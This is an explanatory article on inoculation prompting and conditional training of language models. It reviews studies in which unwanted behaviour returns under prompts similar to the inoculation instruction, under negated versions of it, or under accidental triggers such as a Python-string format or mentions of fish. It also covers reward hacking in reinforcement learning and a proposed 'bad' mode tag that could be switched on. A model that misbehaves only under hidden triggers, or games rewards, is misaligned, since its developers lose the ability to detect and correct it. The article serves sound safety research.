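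Even the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the behaviour back at substantial rates. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some models but raised the rate to 90% in others, although the models were trained on identical data and differed only in their random seeds. With a different inoculation instruction, only prompts very close to that instruction brought the behaviour back. How reliably the behaviour stays tied to the training instruction therefore depends on the instruction's wording and on the random seed.

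An invented label doesn't solve the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a made-up "quarantine" token in the instructions. Three test prompts without the token all raised misalignment, and instructions that negated the original often did too. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. The prompts that revived the behaviour most strongly also put the network into internal states closer to those produced by the inoculation instruction. A negated instruction shares many words with the original, which could be enough to bring the states close together.

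### Labels that nobody wrote

The same thing can happen without a deliberate label. Dubiński and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations. On ordinary questions, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, it did so 22.3% of the time. Only the bad examples were code, so a code-like format worked as a label.

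In another mixture, recipes were poisonous only if they contained fish. The finetuned model answered general questions harmlessly but gave some misaligned answers when the same questions mentioned fishing or the sea. Its score on a standard truthfulness test didn't fall, so that test wouldn't have revealed the problem.

This makes filtering look better, provided the filter finds the bad examples. A model trained on all the data may seem safe because the tests don't resemble the bad examples. Finishing training on clean text helps but may not remove all the bad behaviour. After finetuning GPT-4o on insecure code, Dubiński and colleagues trained it on 10,000 harmless conversations. Misaligned answers nearly disappeared on ordinary questions, but were still about ten times as common with the Python prompt as without it, at 0.41%. That is a large reduction, but the remaining rate could matter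 in a system that answers millions of requests.

### Inoculation in reinforcement learning

Anthropic tried inoculation in its own reinforcement learning in late 2025. According to Dubiński and colleagues, some instructions told the model that reward hacking was allowed on coding tasks, and this substantially reduced emergent misalignment. Another model from the same work received later safety training instead and still misbehaved in some contexts.

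General instructions were enough for Anthropic, but Wichers and colleagues needed quite specific ones for finetuning. Alex Mallen, one of Wichers's co-authors, points out that developers can write a specific instruction only if they know how the model will cheat. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its answers with the instruction in its prompt, so training can reinforce only cheating that the model already does under that instruction. The instruction therefore needs to account for less of the cheating.

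Dubiński and colleagues tested this idea with finetuning. They told GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions and trained it on its own answers. They first removed every answer containing a word that began with "a", because a model learns almost nothing from an unaltered sample of its own output. When they restored the instruction, 11.6% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% for a GPT-4.1 trained on another model's wrong answers. Harmless and opposite versions of the instruction no longer had any effect on the model trained on its own answers. Training on a model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Including the model's reasoning in the training data also reduced the problem without removing it. These results suggest that Anthropic's setting is more favourable to inoculation than ordinary finetuning, but they come from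 small experiments without reinforcement learning.

### The "bad" mode as a control

After conditional training or inoculation, a model can still behave badly on request. Some people see this as an advantage. A 2023 forum post, *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, builds on Korbak and colleagues' work and proposes tagging behaviours such as deceit, anger and criminality throughout the pretraining text. ("P(DOOM)" is slang for an estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.) Because the model learns to predict the tags, a developer can set the probability of an unwanted tag to zero during generation.

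In the three-response example, blocking "bad" forces the model to write "good", which gives the 64% share without a label from the user. The probability of the blocked label is also a warning signal, much like the one SafeBeam uses. If a user's prompt raises it from the usual 0.62 to 0.95, the developer can end the conversation or have a person review it.

The tags are also more flexible than a single filter. A novelist's assistant may need to write angry characters, while a customer service bot should never sound angry, and a developer could use one model for both by blocking different tags. The developer could lower a tag's probability instead of blocking it, or change the settings partway through a conversation.

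The post's claim that a model with blocked tags would never imitate a badly behaved character is too strong. In the example, 36% of responses after "good" get a bad rating even at the optimum. A tag also covers only what the classifier recognised in the training text. The post also says that skilled attacks would probably be hard to resist, and that the method might not extend to AI that invents new kinds of misbehaviour.

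One reader of the post objected that a model unable to write "bad" text couldn't explain why something is bad or warn anyone about it. The author replied that the tags should mark deceit itself, not reports of someone else's deceit. The classifier would then have to distinguish the two reliably, which is harder than spotting words associated with lying.

### The "bad" mode as a capability

Another reader worried that a bug or leaked weights could turn the "bad" mode on. The author agreed that publishing a model with a working tag for criminality would be unwise. He suggested training a second model to copy the first with the tag permanently off, and releasing only the copy. The copy would probably be worse at writing crime fiction. A developer who kept the original secure could still use its "bad" mode to test other safety measures.

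The labels make bad behaviour easier to obtain. In the three-response example, 62% of the base model's responses get a bad rating. This falls to 36% after filtering but rises to 78% when someone gives the conditional model the "bad" label. The effect varies in real models. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made two of their six models more likely to follow requests for the unwanted behaviour. One of these, Qwen 2.5 7B, also became more likely to follow harmful requests in general. The researchers suggest adding examples of refusals to the training data.

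Deleting bad examples helps prevent a capability when they contain knowledge that the model lacks, such as instructions for making a poison. If the model wrote the bad answers itself, it already had the capability, and labelling them mainly gives users a convenient way to ask for more. Tan and colleagues draw a related distinction between inoculation and unlearning. Unlearning tries to remove a capability, whereas inoculated traits are still fairly easy to bring out.

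A developer can also try to remove the mode after training. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a second round of training for inoculated models. The model first answers prompts without the inoculation instruction, then is trained to give the same answers when the instruction is added back. This removes the control that the forum post's proposal was meant to keep. It also directly trains the model only on prompts that the developer thought to include, while the behaviour in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments often came back under prompts that nobody would have thought to include.
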